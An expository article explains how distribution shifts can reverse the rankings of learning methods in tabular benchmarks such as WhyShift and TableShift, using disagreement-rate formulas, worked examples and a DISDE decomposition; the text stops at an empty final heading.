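# How rankings of learning methods change with the target population in distribution-shift benchmarks

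## Sources, targets and what a benchmark ranks

A distribution-shift benchmark is a set of datasets and tests that measures how well predictive models work on a population other than the one that supplied their training data. The training population is the *source*. The *target* is the population on which researchers test the model or someone later uses it. The target might be the patients of a hospital that bought a risk score developed elsewhere, or this year's tax returns when a tax office checks them with last year's fraud model. These benchmarks usually rank learning methods by their score on the target.

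The ranking of methods can depend heavily on which target the researchers picked. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking varied a lot from one target state to another within the US, even when the prediction task and the source stayed the same. Their benchmark, WhyShift, consists of tabular data, and three of its five datasets come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS). One task, ACS Income, is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, using nine features that include age, education, occupation and working hours.

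### From method to rank

A *source-target pair* is one source and one target for the same prediction task, such as ACS Income with California as the source and Puerto Rico as the target. People often use "the model" for three things that need separate names. A *method* is a learning program such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. A *configuration* is a method with its settings fixed, which for XGBoost include the depth of the trees and the learning rate. A *model* is the result of running a configuration on a set of data, such as 20,000 Californian records, and it can make predictions for anyone whose nine features are known.

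Liu and colleagues tried up to 200 configurations of each of 22 methods in each setting, more than 86,000 in all. Each method gets one score in a ranking, so researchers must choose one of its configurations. In *source validation*, they choose the configuration that scores best on held-out source data, the only data they would have before deployment. In *oracle validation*, they choose the one that scores best on held-out labelled data from the target. Liu and colleagues use source validation unless they state otherwise.

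A method's *rank* on a target is its position when the methods are ordered by score, with 1 the best. For models trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues report average accuracies of 73.2 per cent for logistic regression, 72.9 for random forests, 71.7 for XGBoost and 68.9 for a neural network. Logistic regression has rank 1 among these four, but it drops to rank 2 if the list includes a fairness method that scored 73.6, even though its own accuracy is the same. A rank is therefore only meaningful for a stated list of methods and a stated score. A *rank reversal* occurs when two methods are in one order on one target and in the opposite order on another.

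### How two populations can differ

Write $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X),$$

and either factor can change between source and target.

An *X-shift*, also called covariate shift, is a change in $P(X)$. The target contains a different mix of people, but people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome as before. Liu and colleagues created one artificially from Californian records by splitting the population at about age 25, drawing 80 per cent of the source from the younger group and reversing the proportions in the target. A model trained on this source has few examples of older workers, but what it can learn from them still holds in the target.

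A *Y|X-shift* is a change in $P(Y|X)$. Take two people of the same age, occupation, education and working hours, one in California and one in Puerto Rico. Their chances of earning more than 50,000 dollars differ, and no amount of extra Californian data would reveal by how much. Such shifts often come from something the dataset lacks. If $C$ is an unrecorded feature, then

$$P(Y|X) = \sum_c P(Y|X, C=c)\,P(C=c|X).$$

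Even if the first factor in the sum is the same everywhere, $P(Y|X)$ changes if people with the same recorded features differ in $C$ from place to place. Liu and colleagues identified English proficiency as one example of $C$ for California and Puerto Rico.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is. In the ACS Income data, 41.1 per cent of Californians earn more than 50,000 dollars, compared with 27.0 per cent of people in South Dakota and 10.6 per cent in Puerto Rico. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines the term strictly, as a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X|Y)$, the distribution of features among people with the same outcome, stays the same. The census shares show that $P(Y)$ differs between these places, but not whether $P(X|Y)$ does. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, use the term for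 any change in $P(Y)$ and note that this is looser than usual.

Label shift overlaps with the other two factors. By Bayes' rule, if $P(X|Y)$ stays fixed and the outcome becomes rarer, the odds of that outcome fall by the same ratio for everybody. Going from the Californian share to the Puerto Rican one multiplies the odds by about 0.17, so a person with a 60 per cent chance of a high income in California would have a chance of about 20 per cent in Puerto Rico. Strict label shift therefore causes a Y|X-shift. Outcome shares can also change without a Y|X-shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes a "pure" covariate shift, which leaves $P(Y)$ alone, from a "mixed" one, in which $P(Y)$ changes only because the mix of people did. For example, an older population may contain more high earners only because older workers earn more. A gap in outcome shares is easy to measure,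 but it is poor evidence of which kind of shift produced it. Gardner and colleagues expect nearly every real case to combine all three changes in unknown proportions.

### The methods under comparison

The usual way to train a model is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the source data. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Logistic regression does this with a weighted sum of the features, and neural networks do it with layers of simple nonlinear units (the benchmarks use a plain version, the multilayer perceptron). Boosted trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, add decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain. None of these methods accounts for a target population that differs from the source. Trees still belong in the comparison because they perform so well on tabular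 data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt had already criticised earlier work on robust and fair learning for often leaving them out in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022).

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the average loss on the source with the worst average loss over a set of distributions near it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}(P)} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big].$$

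Here $P$ is the source, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{P}(P)$ is the *ambiguity set*, whose *radius* limits how far its members may lie from $P$. The inner step finds the distribution in the set on which the current model does worst, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Versions of DRO differ in how they define the set. χ²-DRO bounds a statistical distance from $P$ called the χ²-divergence. CVaR-DRO, named after the financial risk measure conditional value at risk, considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20,000 training records, the worst-case loss is the average over the 2,000 records with the highest loss.

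Most DRO methods let the joint distribution of features and outcomes vary inside the ambiguity set. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) consider this often too cautious. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, they develop a version that lets only the distribution of $X$ vary, which suits an X-shift. They concede that its main assumption, a fixed $P(Y|X)$, may be too optimistic when unmeasured variables differ between groups, and they extend the method to allow for some confounding.

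*Group DRO* minimises the highest loss among groups that the researcher defines in the source before training, and it needs no distance. Liu and colleagues group the ACS data by sex, while Gardner and colleagues group by the subpopulations, or domains, that make up the training data.

Reweighting methods come from work on imbalanced data, where one outcome or group is much rarer than another. They either discard records from the larger class until the classes are equal or give records from the smaller class more weight. In the Californian income data, giving the two outcomes equal total weight makes each high earner count about 1.43 times as much as each person below the threshold. Just Train Twice, a related method, trains a first model and then gives extra weight to the records it got wrong.

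Fairness methods restrict how predictions may differ between groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires a model to predict a high income at the same rate for men and women, while equal opportunity requires it to identify actual high earners at the same rate in both groups. Some methods impose the constraint during training, and others adjust the predictions of a trained model. These methods are meant to make treatment equal within a population, but Liu and colleagues included them because earlier studies had suggested that they might also reduce the effect of a shift.

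DRO, reweighting and fairness constraints all need a *base model* to act on. In WhyShift, the DRO methods train neural networks, whereas the reweighting and fairness methods use XGBoost, so a DRO method and a reweighting method in the same table differ in base model as well as in their approach to robustness. The choice of base models was partly practical, because trees are hard to adapt to DRO. *DRO* (2025), which describes a software library for DRO methods, attributes the general difficulty to the min-max problem, which is tractable only for some combinations of model and loss.

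TableShift, Gardner and colleagues' benchmark, also includes domain-generalisation methods, which look for patterns common to several training domains and so need at least two. Neither benchmark includes TabPFN, a pre-trained neural network that predicts from a batch of labelled examples. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses it as a baseline, with 1,024 labelled source records.

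### Three ways to score a model

*Accuracy*, the share of predictions that are correct, is the usual headline figure, but it can mislead when one outcome is rare. In the Puerto Rican data, a rule that predicts "below 50,000 dollars" for everybody would be right for 89.4 per cent of people, while none of the 22 methods that Liu and colleagues trained on Californian data did better than 73.6 per cent.

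*Macro-F1* guards against this. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that the model finds. F1 combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 values over all outcomes, however rare each of them is. The rule above has an F1 of about 0.94 on low incomes and 0 on high ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

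*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group within a target for which it is least accurate. If a model is right for 80 per cent of a group that makes up nine tenths of the target and for 60 per cent of the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is 78 per cent and its worst-group accuracy is 60 per cent. Liu and colleagues also report worst-domain accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across a list of target states rather than across groups within one target.

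A method can rank high on one of these scores and low on another, even with the same model and the same target. It helps to check that both rankings use the same score before attributing a change in order to the target population.

### What has to stay fixed

If logistic regression beats XGBoost in one column of a benchmark table and loses to it in the next, the meaning of the reversal depends on what else changed between the columns.

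| What changes | What stays fixed | Example from WhyShift | What could explain a new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Task, source and trained models | Income: California to Puerto Rico, then California to South Dakota | The target population, or chance in the test sample |
| Source and target | Task | Public health insurance: Nebraska to Louisiana, then New York in 2010 to New York in 2017 | Also the source population, the amount of training data and the outcome of tuning |
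| Task, source and target | The list of methods | Income from California to Puerto Rico, then taxi journeys from New York City to Bogotá | Also the outcome to predict and the features available |

A comparison isolates the effect of the target population only if the target changes and the source stays the same. For example, each method trained on Californian data makes its predictions for South Dakota and Puerto Rico with the same parameters, provided that researchers reuse the trained models and choose configurations by source validation. Under oracle validation, researchers may choose a different configuration for each target, in which case the models change along with the population.

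Changing the source introduces differences unrelated to the target. Liu and colleagues also trained income models in South Dakota, which has 4,899 records in their data. After setting aside a fifth for validation, they had about 3,900 for training, compared with 20,000 for California. Some methods need more data than others, so the ranking could change for that reason alone.

Results on different tasks are hardly comparable. ACS Income has nine features and the US Accident dataset in WhyShift has 47, so a method that handles many features well benefits from switching to the second task, regardless of the population.

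In typical benchmark tables, however, the columns differ in more than the target population. TableShift contains 15 tasks with one shift each, from predicting students' answers at unfamiliar schools to predicting the repayment of home-equity loans. The main WhyShift results cover seven source-target pairs. Two concern income and two concern public health insurance, but no two share a source. Such tables are good evidence on whether a method does well across a variety of problems, but they cannot establish that the target population caused a reversal in ranking between two columns. WhyShift's less prominent results for one source and up to 50 targets are the useful ones for that purpose.

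## Why a change of target alone can reverse two methods

Suppose two methods have each produced a model from the same Californian records. Call the models $f$ and $g$, and keep both exactly as they are while the target changes. Each predicts one of two outcomes for every person. On a target $Q$, their accuracies differ by

$$\Delta_Q = \mathrm{Acc}_Q(f)-\mathrm{Acc}_Q(g) = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathbf{1}[f(X)\neq g(X)]\,\big(2P_Q(Y=f(X)|X)-1\big)\Big].$$

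The average is over the people in $Q$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[f(X)\neq g(X)]$ equals 1 for people on whom the models disagree and 0 for everyone else. Model $f$ ranks above $g$ when $\Delta_Q$ is positive and below it when $\Delta_Q$ is negative, so their ranking reverses between two targets when $\Delta_Q$ changes sign.

### Where the formula comes from

If $f$ and $g$ make the same prediction for people in the target who share the same features $x$, they are right about the same people, so this group adds nothing to the accuracy gap. If the predictions differ, exactly one model is right about each person, because there are only two outcomes. If $f$ is right for a share $p$ of the group, then $g$ is right for $1-p$, and $f$ leads within the group by $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. The overall gap on $Q$ is the average of these group gaps, weighted by each group's size.

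The gap therefore depends on where the models disagree, what share of the target population falls there, and which model is right about those people. Training determines where the models disagree. An X-shift can change the share of people there by changing $P_Q(X)$, and a Y|X-shift can change each model's accuracy on them by changing $P_Q(Y|X)$.

A shorter version is useful below. Let $\rho$ be the *disagreement rate*, the share of people in the target about whom the models disagree, and let $s$ be the share of those people for whom $f$ is right. Then

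$$\Delta_Q=\rho\,(2s-1),$$

so $f$ is ahead whenever it is right in more than half of the disagreements, however few there are.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, traces the idea to McNemar's 1947 work and uses it to check whether an updated model is worse than the one it replaces. When there are more than two possible outcomes, two models can disagree and both be wrong, and these cases also add nothing to the gap between them.

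### Two regions and two kinds of shift

Suppose $f$ and $g$ disagree about only two groups of people. Region A contains people who work long hours in manual jobs, and region B contains people who work short hours in professional jobs. In A, $f$ predicts a high income and $g$ a low one, and in B the predictions are reversed. In the source population, 6 per cent of people are in A, and $f$ is right for 70 per cent of them. Another 4 per cent are in B, and $f$ is right for 40 per cent of them.

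Out of 10,000 people, 600 are in A and 400 are in B. In A, $f$ is correct for 420 people and $g$ for 180, so $f$ leads by 240. In B, $f$ is correct for 160 people and $g$ for 240, so $g$ leads by 80. Overall, $f$ leads by 160 people in 10,000, or 1.6 percentage points.

| Population | People in A | People in B | $f$ right in A | $f$ right in B | $f$ right in all disagreements | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
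| Source | 6% | 4% | 70% | 40% | 58% | $f$ by 1.6 points |
| X-shift | 2% | 8% | 70% | 40% | 46% | $g$ by 0.8 |
| Y\|X-shift | 6% | 4% | 45% | 40% | 43% | $g$ by 1.4 |
| Both shifts | 2% | 8% | 45% | 40% | 41% | $g$ by 1.8 |
| Shifts that cancel | 2% | 8% | 70% | 55% | 58% | $f$ by 1.6 |

In the second row, the target has fewer manual workers on long hours and more professionals on short hours. The chance of a high income given a person's features is unchanged, but $g$ is now ahead because more of the disagreements fall where $g$ is usually right. In the third row, the mix of people is the same as in the source, but manual jobs pay less. Only 45 per cent of the people in A now have high incomes, so $f$'s prediction for them is wrong more often than right, and this shift alone also puts $g$ ahead.

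Smaller changes than those in these rows can reverse the ranking. If $x$ per cent of the population moves from A to B and nothing else changes, $f$ leads by $1.6-0.6x$ points, which reaches zero when $x$ is about 2.7. If only the outcomes in A change, $f$ falls behind once it is right about fewer than 56.7 per cent of the people there. It would then still be the better model in A, but its lead there would no longer offset its deficit in B.

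In the last row of the table, two substantial shifts leave the lead unchanged, so a stable order is not evidence that two populations are alike. In the fourth row, the X-shift alone moves the gap by 2.4 points and the Y|X-shift alone moves it by 3.0, but together they move it by 3.4 rather than 5.4, because the change in A matters less once A is small. The X-shift therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 3.4 points if it comes first in the calculation, but only 0.4 if it comes second. How much of a reversal is due to each kind of shift depends on the mix of people used to compare the outcomes.

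Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky face this problem in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) when they explain a drop in one model's performance. They construct a shared population that gives most weight to features common in both source and target. On this population, they compare the model's expected loss under the source's $P(Y|X)$ and under the target's. They attribute the difference to Y|X-shift and the rest of the drop to X-shift. The same calculation would work for the gap between two models, although the result would still depend somewhat on the choice of shared population.

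### A straight line between two targets

The formula $1.6-0.6x$ is a straight line. Whenever two populations are mixed in varying proportions, each model's accuracy changes linearly with the proportion, so the ranking of two models can reverse at most once as the proportion increases.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, rely on this property to rank models that answer questions about images. In their setting, a cue such as text pasted on a picture can point to the wrong answer, and a target differs from the source in how often this happens. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on bird photographs, and estimated that each unit of shift towards one target added 31 points to Qwen's error but only 4 to LLaVA's. Qwen had the lower error on the source but the higher error on the target, at 53.8 per cent compared with 48.8 for LLaVA. The linear relationship is exact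 only when the content of each kind of item stays the same and just the proportions change. When Mohammad and Younis put several misleading cues on the same item, the drop in accuracy differed from the sum of the separate drops by 14 points on average.

If two models change places between two targets, any score that is the same for all targets must put them in the wrong order on one of the two. Source accuracy is such a score, so choosing between two methods by source accuracy alone will be wrong on at least one target whenever their ranking reverses.

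### How an X-shift can reverse methods that a better model would beat

Liu and colleagues suggest that one robust model may do well on many targets under X-shifts, but that under Y|X-shifts doing well on one target may require doing worse on others. The second row of the table, where an X-shift alone reverses $f$ and $g$, does not contradict this, because the reversal concerns two particular models and the suggestion concerns the best possible one.

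Suppose a third model $h$ predicts as $f$ does in A and as $g$ does in B. It beats $f$ by 0.8 points and $g$ by 2.4 points on the source, and by 1.6 and 0.8 points after the X-shift. As long as $P(Y|X)$ stays the same, $h$ is at least as good as either model whatever the sizes of A and B. After the Y|X-shift, $h$ loses to $g$ by 0.6 points because $f$ is now less accurate than $g$ in A. An X-shift reverses $f$ and $g$ only because $f$ is better in A and $g$ is better in B. A Y|X-shift can make the right prediction for one target wrong for another, and then no single model can be best on both.

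### Small gaps and large changes in rank

Since $2s-1$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the accuracy gap cannot exceed the disagreement rate. Balachandran states this limit for losses that depend only on the prediction and the outcome. Updates to an existing model often change few predictions. Balachandran puts agreement between the old and new versions at 80 to 99.9 per cent of inputs. Different methods trained on the same data may disagree more.

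Suppose that any two of ten methods predict differently for at most 2 per cent of the people in each target. All ten accuracies then lie within 2 percentage points of each other on every target. One method could still rank first on one target and tenth on the next, but its *regret* on a target, meaning how far its accuracy falls below the best among the compared methods, would never exceed 2 points.

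*Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) compares the predictions of a model built with a quantum method to those of 115 conventional models on batches of 500 items from computer-security data. In one batch, the closest conventional model made a different prediction for only one item, so the quantum model could not beat it by more than 0.2 percentage points. In another, even the closest conventional model differed on 8.8 per cent of items, which allowed a much larger gap in either direction.

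The disagreement rate can be calculated from both models' predictions on the target, without outcome labels. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about the outcomes, the gap between two models can be as large as the disagreement rate in either model's favour. In the two-region example, the models disagree on 10 per cent of people in every row of the table, so a researcher who saw only the features and predictions in the third row could not rule out a lead of 10 points for either model. If the researcher knew that there was only an X-shift, they could use labelled source data to find how often $f$ is right in A and B, then calculate the gap from the new sizes of the regions.

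Researchers should measure the disagreement rate on the target rather than the source. A pure Y|X-shift does not change this rate, because predictions depend only on features. An X-shift can increase it by adding people of a kind rare in training, for whom two methods may extrapolate differently. If no kind of person is more than three times as common in the target as in the source, the rate can at most triple.

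### Shifts that hurt both models equally

In the example, the models agree about 90 per cent of people. Suppose they are right about 80 per cent of these people on the source. Then $f$ is 77.8 per cent accurate and $g$ is 76.2 per cent accurate. Now suppose a Y|X-shift changes outcomes only among the people about whom the models agree, so that the models are right about 60 per cent of them. Both accuracies fall by 18 points, to 59.8 and 58.2 per cent, and $f$ still leads by 1.6 points.

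An X-shift can do the same if it replaces easy cases with hard ones among the people on whom the models agree. If it also makes disagreements rarer without changing how often each model is right in them, the lead shrinks but does not reverse. With $s$ at 58 per cent, lowering the disagreement rate from 10 to 5 per cent would reduce $f$'s lead to 0.8 points.

A large drop in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a ranking will change. Cai and colleagues describe an employment model whose accuracy was 70 per cent in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61 per cent in Maryland. We can't tell from that nine-point drop whether a second model would overtake it. Liu and colleagues found that Y|X-shifts caused most of the large drops in their data, but this does not by itself explain the changes in rank, because the shifts also have to affect people about whom the methods disagree.

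### Label shift and the rarer outcome

Label shift is easiest to follow with two rates. The true positive rate $T$ is the share of actual high earners whom a model identifies, and the false positive rate $F$ is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly predicts to be high earners. Strict label shift leaves $P(X|Y)$ alone, so a fixed model keeps the same $T$ and $F$, and only the share of high earners, $\pi$, changes. The lead of $g$ over $f$ is

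$$\pi\,(T_g-T_f)-(1-\pi)\,(F_g-F_f).$$

If $g$ predicts high incomes more readily than $f$, it usually identifies more of the high earners but also produces more false positives. Suppose $f$ has a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 15 per cent, and $g$ has rates of 80 and 20 per cent. With California's share of high earners, 41.1 per cent, $g$ is more accurate by 1.2 percentage points. With South Dakota's 27.0 per cent, $f$ is more accurate by about 1 point, and with Puerto Rico's 10.6 per cent, by 3.4. These rates are invented, and the real populations differ in more than their outcome shares, but the calculation shows that a change in the share alone could reverse the ranking of two models.

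The disagreement formula gives the same result. Suppose $g$ predicts a high income for everyone that $f$ does, and for some other people too. The models then disagree only about these extra people. In California, 58 per cent of them would be high earners, so $g$ would be right more often than $f$. In Puerto Rico, only 19 per cent would be, so $f$ would be right more often. As the outcome becomes rarer, label shift favours the more cautious model because a growing share of the disputed predictions are false alarms.

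The two models tie when

$$\frac{T_g-T_f}{F_g-F_f}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

which here means that one person in three is a high earner. This is a special case of a condition from Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, who also allow the two kinds of error to have different costs. One of their examples has five negative cases for every positive one. If both errors cost the same, the right-hand side is 5, and the cautious model $f$ would be the better choice. If missing a positive case costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side becomes one fifth, and $g$ would be better on the very same population. A model is at least as good at every class ratio only if its true positive rate is at least as high as the other's and its false positive rate is no higher.

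### When the order must stay the same

If $f$ is right at least half the time at every $x$ where the models disagree, then it is at least as accurate as $g$ in every group of people, and changing the sizes of the groups cannot put $g$ ahead. This holds for any X-shift, provided that $P(Y|X)$ stays the same and the target contains no kinds of people that the source lacks. Higher accuracy on the source as a whole is not enough to guarantee it. In the two-region example, $f$ is more accurate on the source as a whole but fails the condition in region B.

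With many features, researchers cannot compare the two methods at every $x$. They can compare them within broader groups, such as occupations, but this gives a weaker guarantee. If $f$ is at least as accurate as the other method in every group, it stays at least as accurate overall when only the sizes of the groups change. It can still become less accurate than the other method if the mix of people within a group changes.

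The comparison must also use the same target for both models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two language models that write emails. Both succeed on 90 per cent of routine requests, but on difficult ones the old model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the new one 70 per cent. If both receive the same mix of requests, the new model does at least as well. But users bring the new model harder work because its drafts are better, so in the second round eight in nine of its requests are difficult, compared with one in nine for the old model. The new model then succeeds 72.2 per cent of the time and the old one 83.3 per cent. This kind of reversal cannot occur in a benchmark with a fixed target, but it can occur once people use the models.

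A ranking can also stay the same because the lead is large compared with the shift. Under an X-shift, the gap can change by at most the share of the population that must move to turn the source into the target, multiplied by the difference between $f$'s largest and smallest lead at any $x$. Li proves a condition of this form for models that each face their own mix of requests. In the example, 4 per cent of people move, and $f$'s lead ranges from 40 points in A to minus 20 in B. The gap can therefore change by up to 2.4 points, more than the original lead of 1.6, so a reversal is possible.

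A similar test covers shifts of both kinds. It compares the number of cases that only $f$ gets right with the number that only $g$ gets right. If the shift multiplies the first number by at least 0.69 and the second by at most 1.38, $f$ stays ahead as long as it starts with more than twice as many of these cases as $g$. Mania and Sra (2020) estimated these two factors, apart from deviations of less than a point, in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* for the change from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to a newer test set called ImageNetV2. They also constructed a case that fails the test. Two models with accuracies of 60 and 70 per cent make their mistakes independently, so only the better one is right in 28 per cent of cases and only the worse one in 18 per cent. A shift of the same size could raise the worse model's accuracy to 64.6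 per cent and lower the better one's to 57.3 per cent.

Real models usually overlap more than this in the examples they get right. Among the 66 ImageNet models that Mania and Sra examined, the less accurate model of a pair was right where the more accurate one was wrong in fewer than 9 per cent of cases, and in fewer than 5 per cent for about three quarters of pairs. This overlap makes large leads harder to reverse, but when two models are only a point apart in accuracy, a few per cent of cases where just one of them is right are enough to reverse their order.

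### Scores other than accuracy

These results hold for accuracy, both overall and within a single group, but not for F1, because cases on which the models agree affect its denominator. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ten items, four of them positive. The models disagree on three items, one of which is positive. The first model predicts positive for all three, and the second predicts negative. Both models predict positive for three of the remaining items and negative for the other four.

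The second model classifies two of the three disputed items correctly, so its accuracy is 10 points higher wherever the remaining three positives are. If both models label those three negative, the F1 scores for the positive class are 0.20 for the first model and 0 for the second. If both label them positive, the scores are 0.80 and 0.86, and the order reverses. The second model has the higher macro-F1 in both cases, by 3 points when the three are labelled negative and by 9 when they are labelled positive.

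A shift confined to cases on which two methods agree can change their order by F1 without changing their order by accuracy. The potential for such reversals is fairly common. In 28 test settings, some of them from TableShift, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues revealed the true outcome for every item on which two models disagreed. For an average of 20.5 per cent of the model pairs, the hidden outcomes of the remaining items could still have given either model an F1 lead of at least one point. These are possible reversals rather than observed ones.

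## The WhyShift experiments: one source, many targets

WhyShift contains 22 settings, each with one source and up to 50 targets, and Liu and colleagues feature seven of them in their main text. They use four datasets besides ACS Income. In ACS Mobility, the task is to predict whether someone aged 18 to 35 had the same address a year earlier. In ACS Public Coverage, it is to predict whether a person under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. The other two tasks are to predict whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes and whether a traffic accident causes a long delay.

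In most settings, Liu and colleagues randomly drew 20,000 source records for training, another 20,000 for validation and 20,000 target records for testing. For taxis and accidents, they drew 8,000. They tried 200 randomly chosen configurations of most methods, but their grid has only 23 for logistic regression and 96 for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximizes the margin between two outcomes. For methods that modify a base model, they combined the method's own settings with the base model's ten best configurations.

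The results for the featured settings average ten models per method. Liu and colleagues describe these models in one place as the ten best configurations and in another as ten runs of the best configuration, so the published standard deviations are hard to interpret.

### Dividing a drop in accuracy between two kinds of shift

To describe each shift, Liu and colleagues used the method that Cai and colleagues developed for explaining a drop in one model's performance. It is called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on people with features $x$ in the source, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected loss on people with the same features in the target. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the features in the two populations, the shared population $S$ has a density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, which is large only where both $p$ and $q$ are. The increase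 in loss from source to target then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The middle part measures the Y|X-shift, and the other two add up to the X-shift. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, illustrates the difference between the first and last parts with a model that predicts employment. If the source contains nobody over 25 and the target is the general population, the drop appears in the last part, because the model was not trained on older people. If the source contains some older people but too few, a substantial portion of the drop moves to the first part, and giving more weight to the older people in the source may help.

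Suppose 80 per cent of the source is young and 20 per cent is old, and the target has the opposite proportions. The model is wrong about 10 per cent of young people and 20 per cent of old people in the source, and about 15 and 30 per cent in the target, so its overall error rises from 12 to 27 per cent. The shared population is half young and half old, and the error on it is 15 per cent with the source's outcomes and 22.5 per cent with the target's. The 15-point increase therefore splits into 3 points (from 12 to 15), 7.5 points (from 15 to 22.5) and 4.5 points (from 22.5 to 27). DISDE would attribute the 7.5 points, half of the increase, to Y|X-shift.

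With real data, $p$ and $q$ are unknown, so researchers train a classifier to tell source records from target records by their features. If the two samples are the same size, each source record gets a weight proportional to the classifier's estimate of the chance that it came from the target, and each target record gets a weight proportional to the estimated chance that it came from the source. Records that clearly belong to one population therefore get little weight. Cai and colleagues measure every loss on held-out data, because otherwise a model that had merely memorised its training records would appear to be affected by a shift.

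The Y|X share is the middle part divided by the total, and it can fall outside the range 0 to 100 per cent. If the target has easier cases than the source but less favourable outcomes for people with the same features, the two contributions have opposite signs and the share exceeds 100 per cent.

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE only to the best XGBoost configuration for each source-target pair, so the share attributed to Y|X-shift describes XGBoost's loss of accuracy rather than any reversal in ranking. Logistic regression was 0.9 points less accurate than XGBoost in California and 1.5 points more accurate in Puerto Rico. Y|X-shift caused 89 per cent of XGBoost's drop, but we can't infer from this how much it contributed to the 2.4-point change in the gap between the two methods.

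Liu and colleagues also looked for the groups with the largest Y|X-shift. They trained one model on Californian outcomes and another on Puerto Rican outcomes, weighted both towards the shared population, and fitted a small decision tree to the gap between their predictions. With XGBoost models, the tree identified graduates who work at least 34.5 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. This narrows down where the outcomes differ, but it doesn't show which methods disagree about these people.

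### The seven featured settings

The table shows the seven settings in order of their Y|X share. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a linear fit on source accuracy, across all configurations of all methods. The rank correlation uses each method's published average accuracy on the source and on the target. It is 1 if the source and target rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

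| Source and target | XGBoost's drop (points) | Y\|X share | $R^2$ | Rank correlation | Most accurate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 | −0.12 | SVM, 74.9% |
| Income: California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 | 0.01 | Threshold, 73.6% |
| Mobility: Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 | −0.26 | Two DORO methods, 78.6% |
| Health insurance: Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 | 0.74 | Four methods based on XGBoost, 70.2% |
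| Accidents: California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 | 0.25 | Logistic regression, 67.7% |
| Health insurance: New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 | 0.91 | Group reweighting, 72.1% |
| Income: younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 | 0.88 | Group reweighting, 82.5% |

Threshold is a fairness method that adjusts XGBoost's predictions after training. DORO is a version of DRO that treats a fixed share of the records, those with the largest losses, as outliers and ignores them.

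Liu and colleagues conclude that source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly when Y|X-shift causes most of the drop, unlike in earlier work on images. The two settings with small Y|X shares have the highest $R^2$, but the pattern does not hold among the other five. Of those five, Taxi has the largest Y|X share and the highest $R^2$, while the accident data have the smallest share and an $R^2$ close to zero.

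$R^2$ can mislead because its calculation includes badly tuned configurations. A configuration that learns almost nothing will usually do badly in both New York and Bogotá, which raises $R^2$ but doesn't help anyone choose between good methods. When each method uses its selected configuration, the source accuracies of the 21 methods in the taxi setting lie within 3.1 points of each other, and the methods' ranking by source accuracy is slightly negatively correlated with their ranking in Bogotá.

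The rank correlations fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion better than $R^2$ does. They are close to zero or negative in the three settings with Y|X shares above 80 per cent, and about 0.9 in the two with shares below 15 per cent. The accidents setting and the Louisiana health insurance setting have almost the same Y|X share, but their correlations are 0.25 and 0.74.

Seven settings are too few to establish a general relationship, especially because the tasks differ and Liu and colleagues chose the targets to represent a wide range of Y|X-shifts. The 22 methods are not independent evidence either, since 12 of them are XGBoost or modifications of it. In Hawaii, the eight methods that do not use trees rank in the top eight, so a single difference between tree-based methods and the rest accounts for much of the negative correlation.

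### How many pairs have large drops

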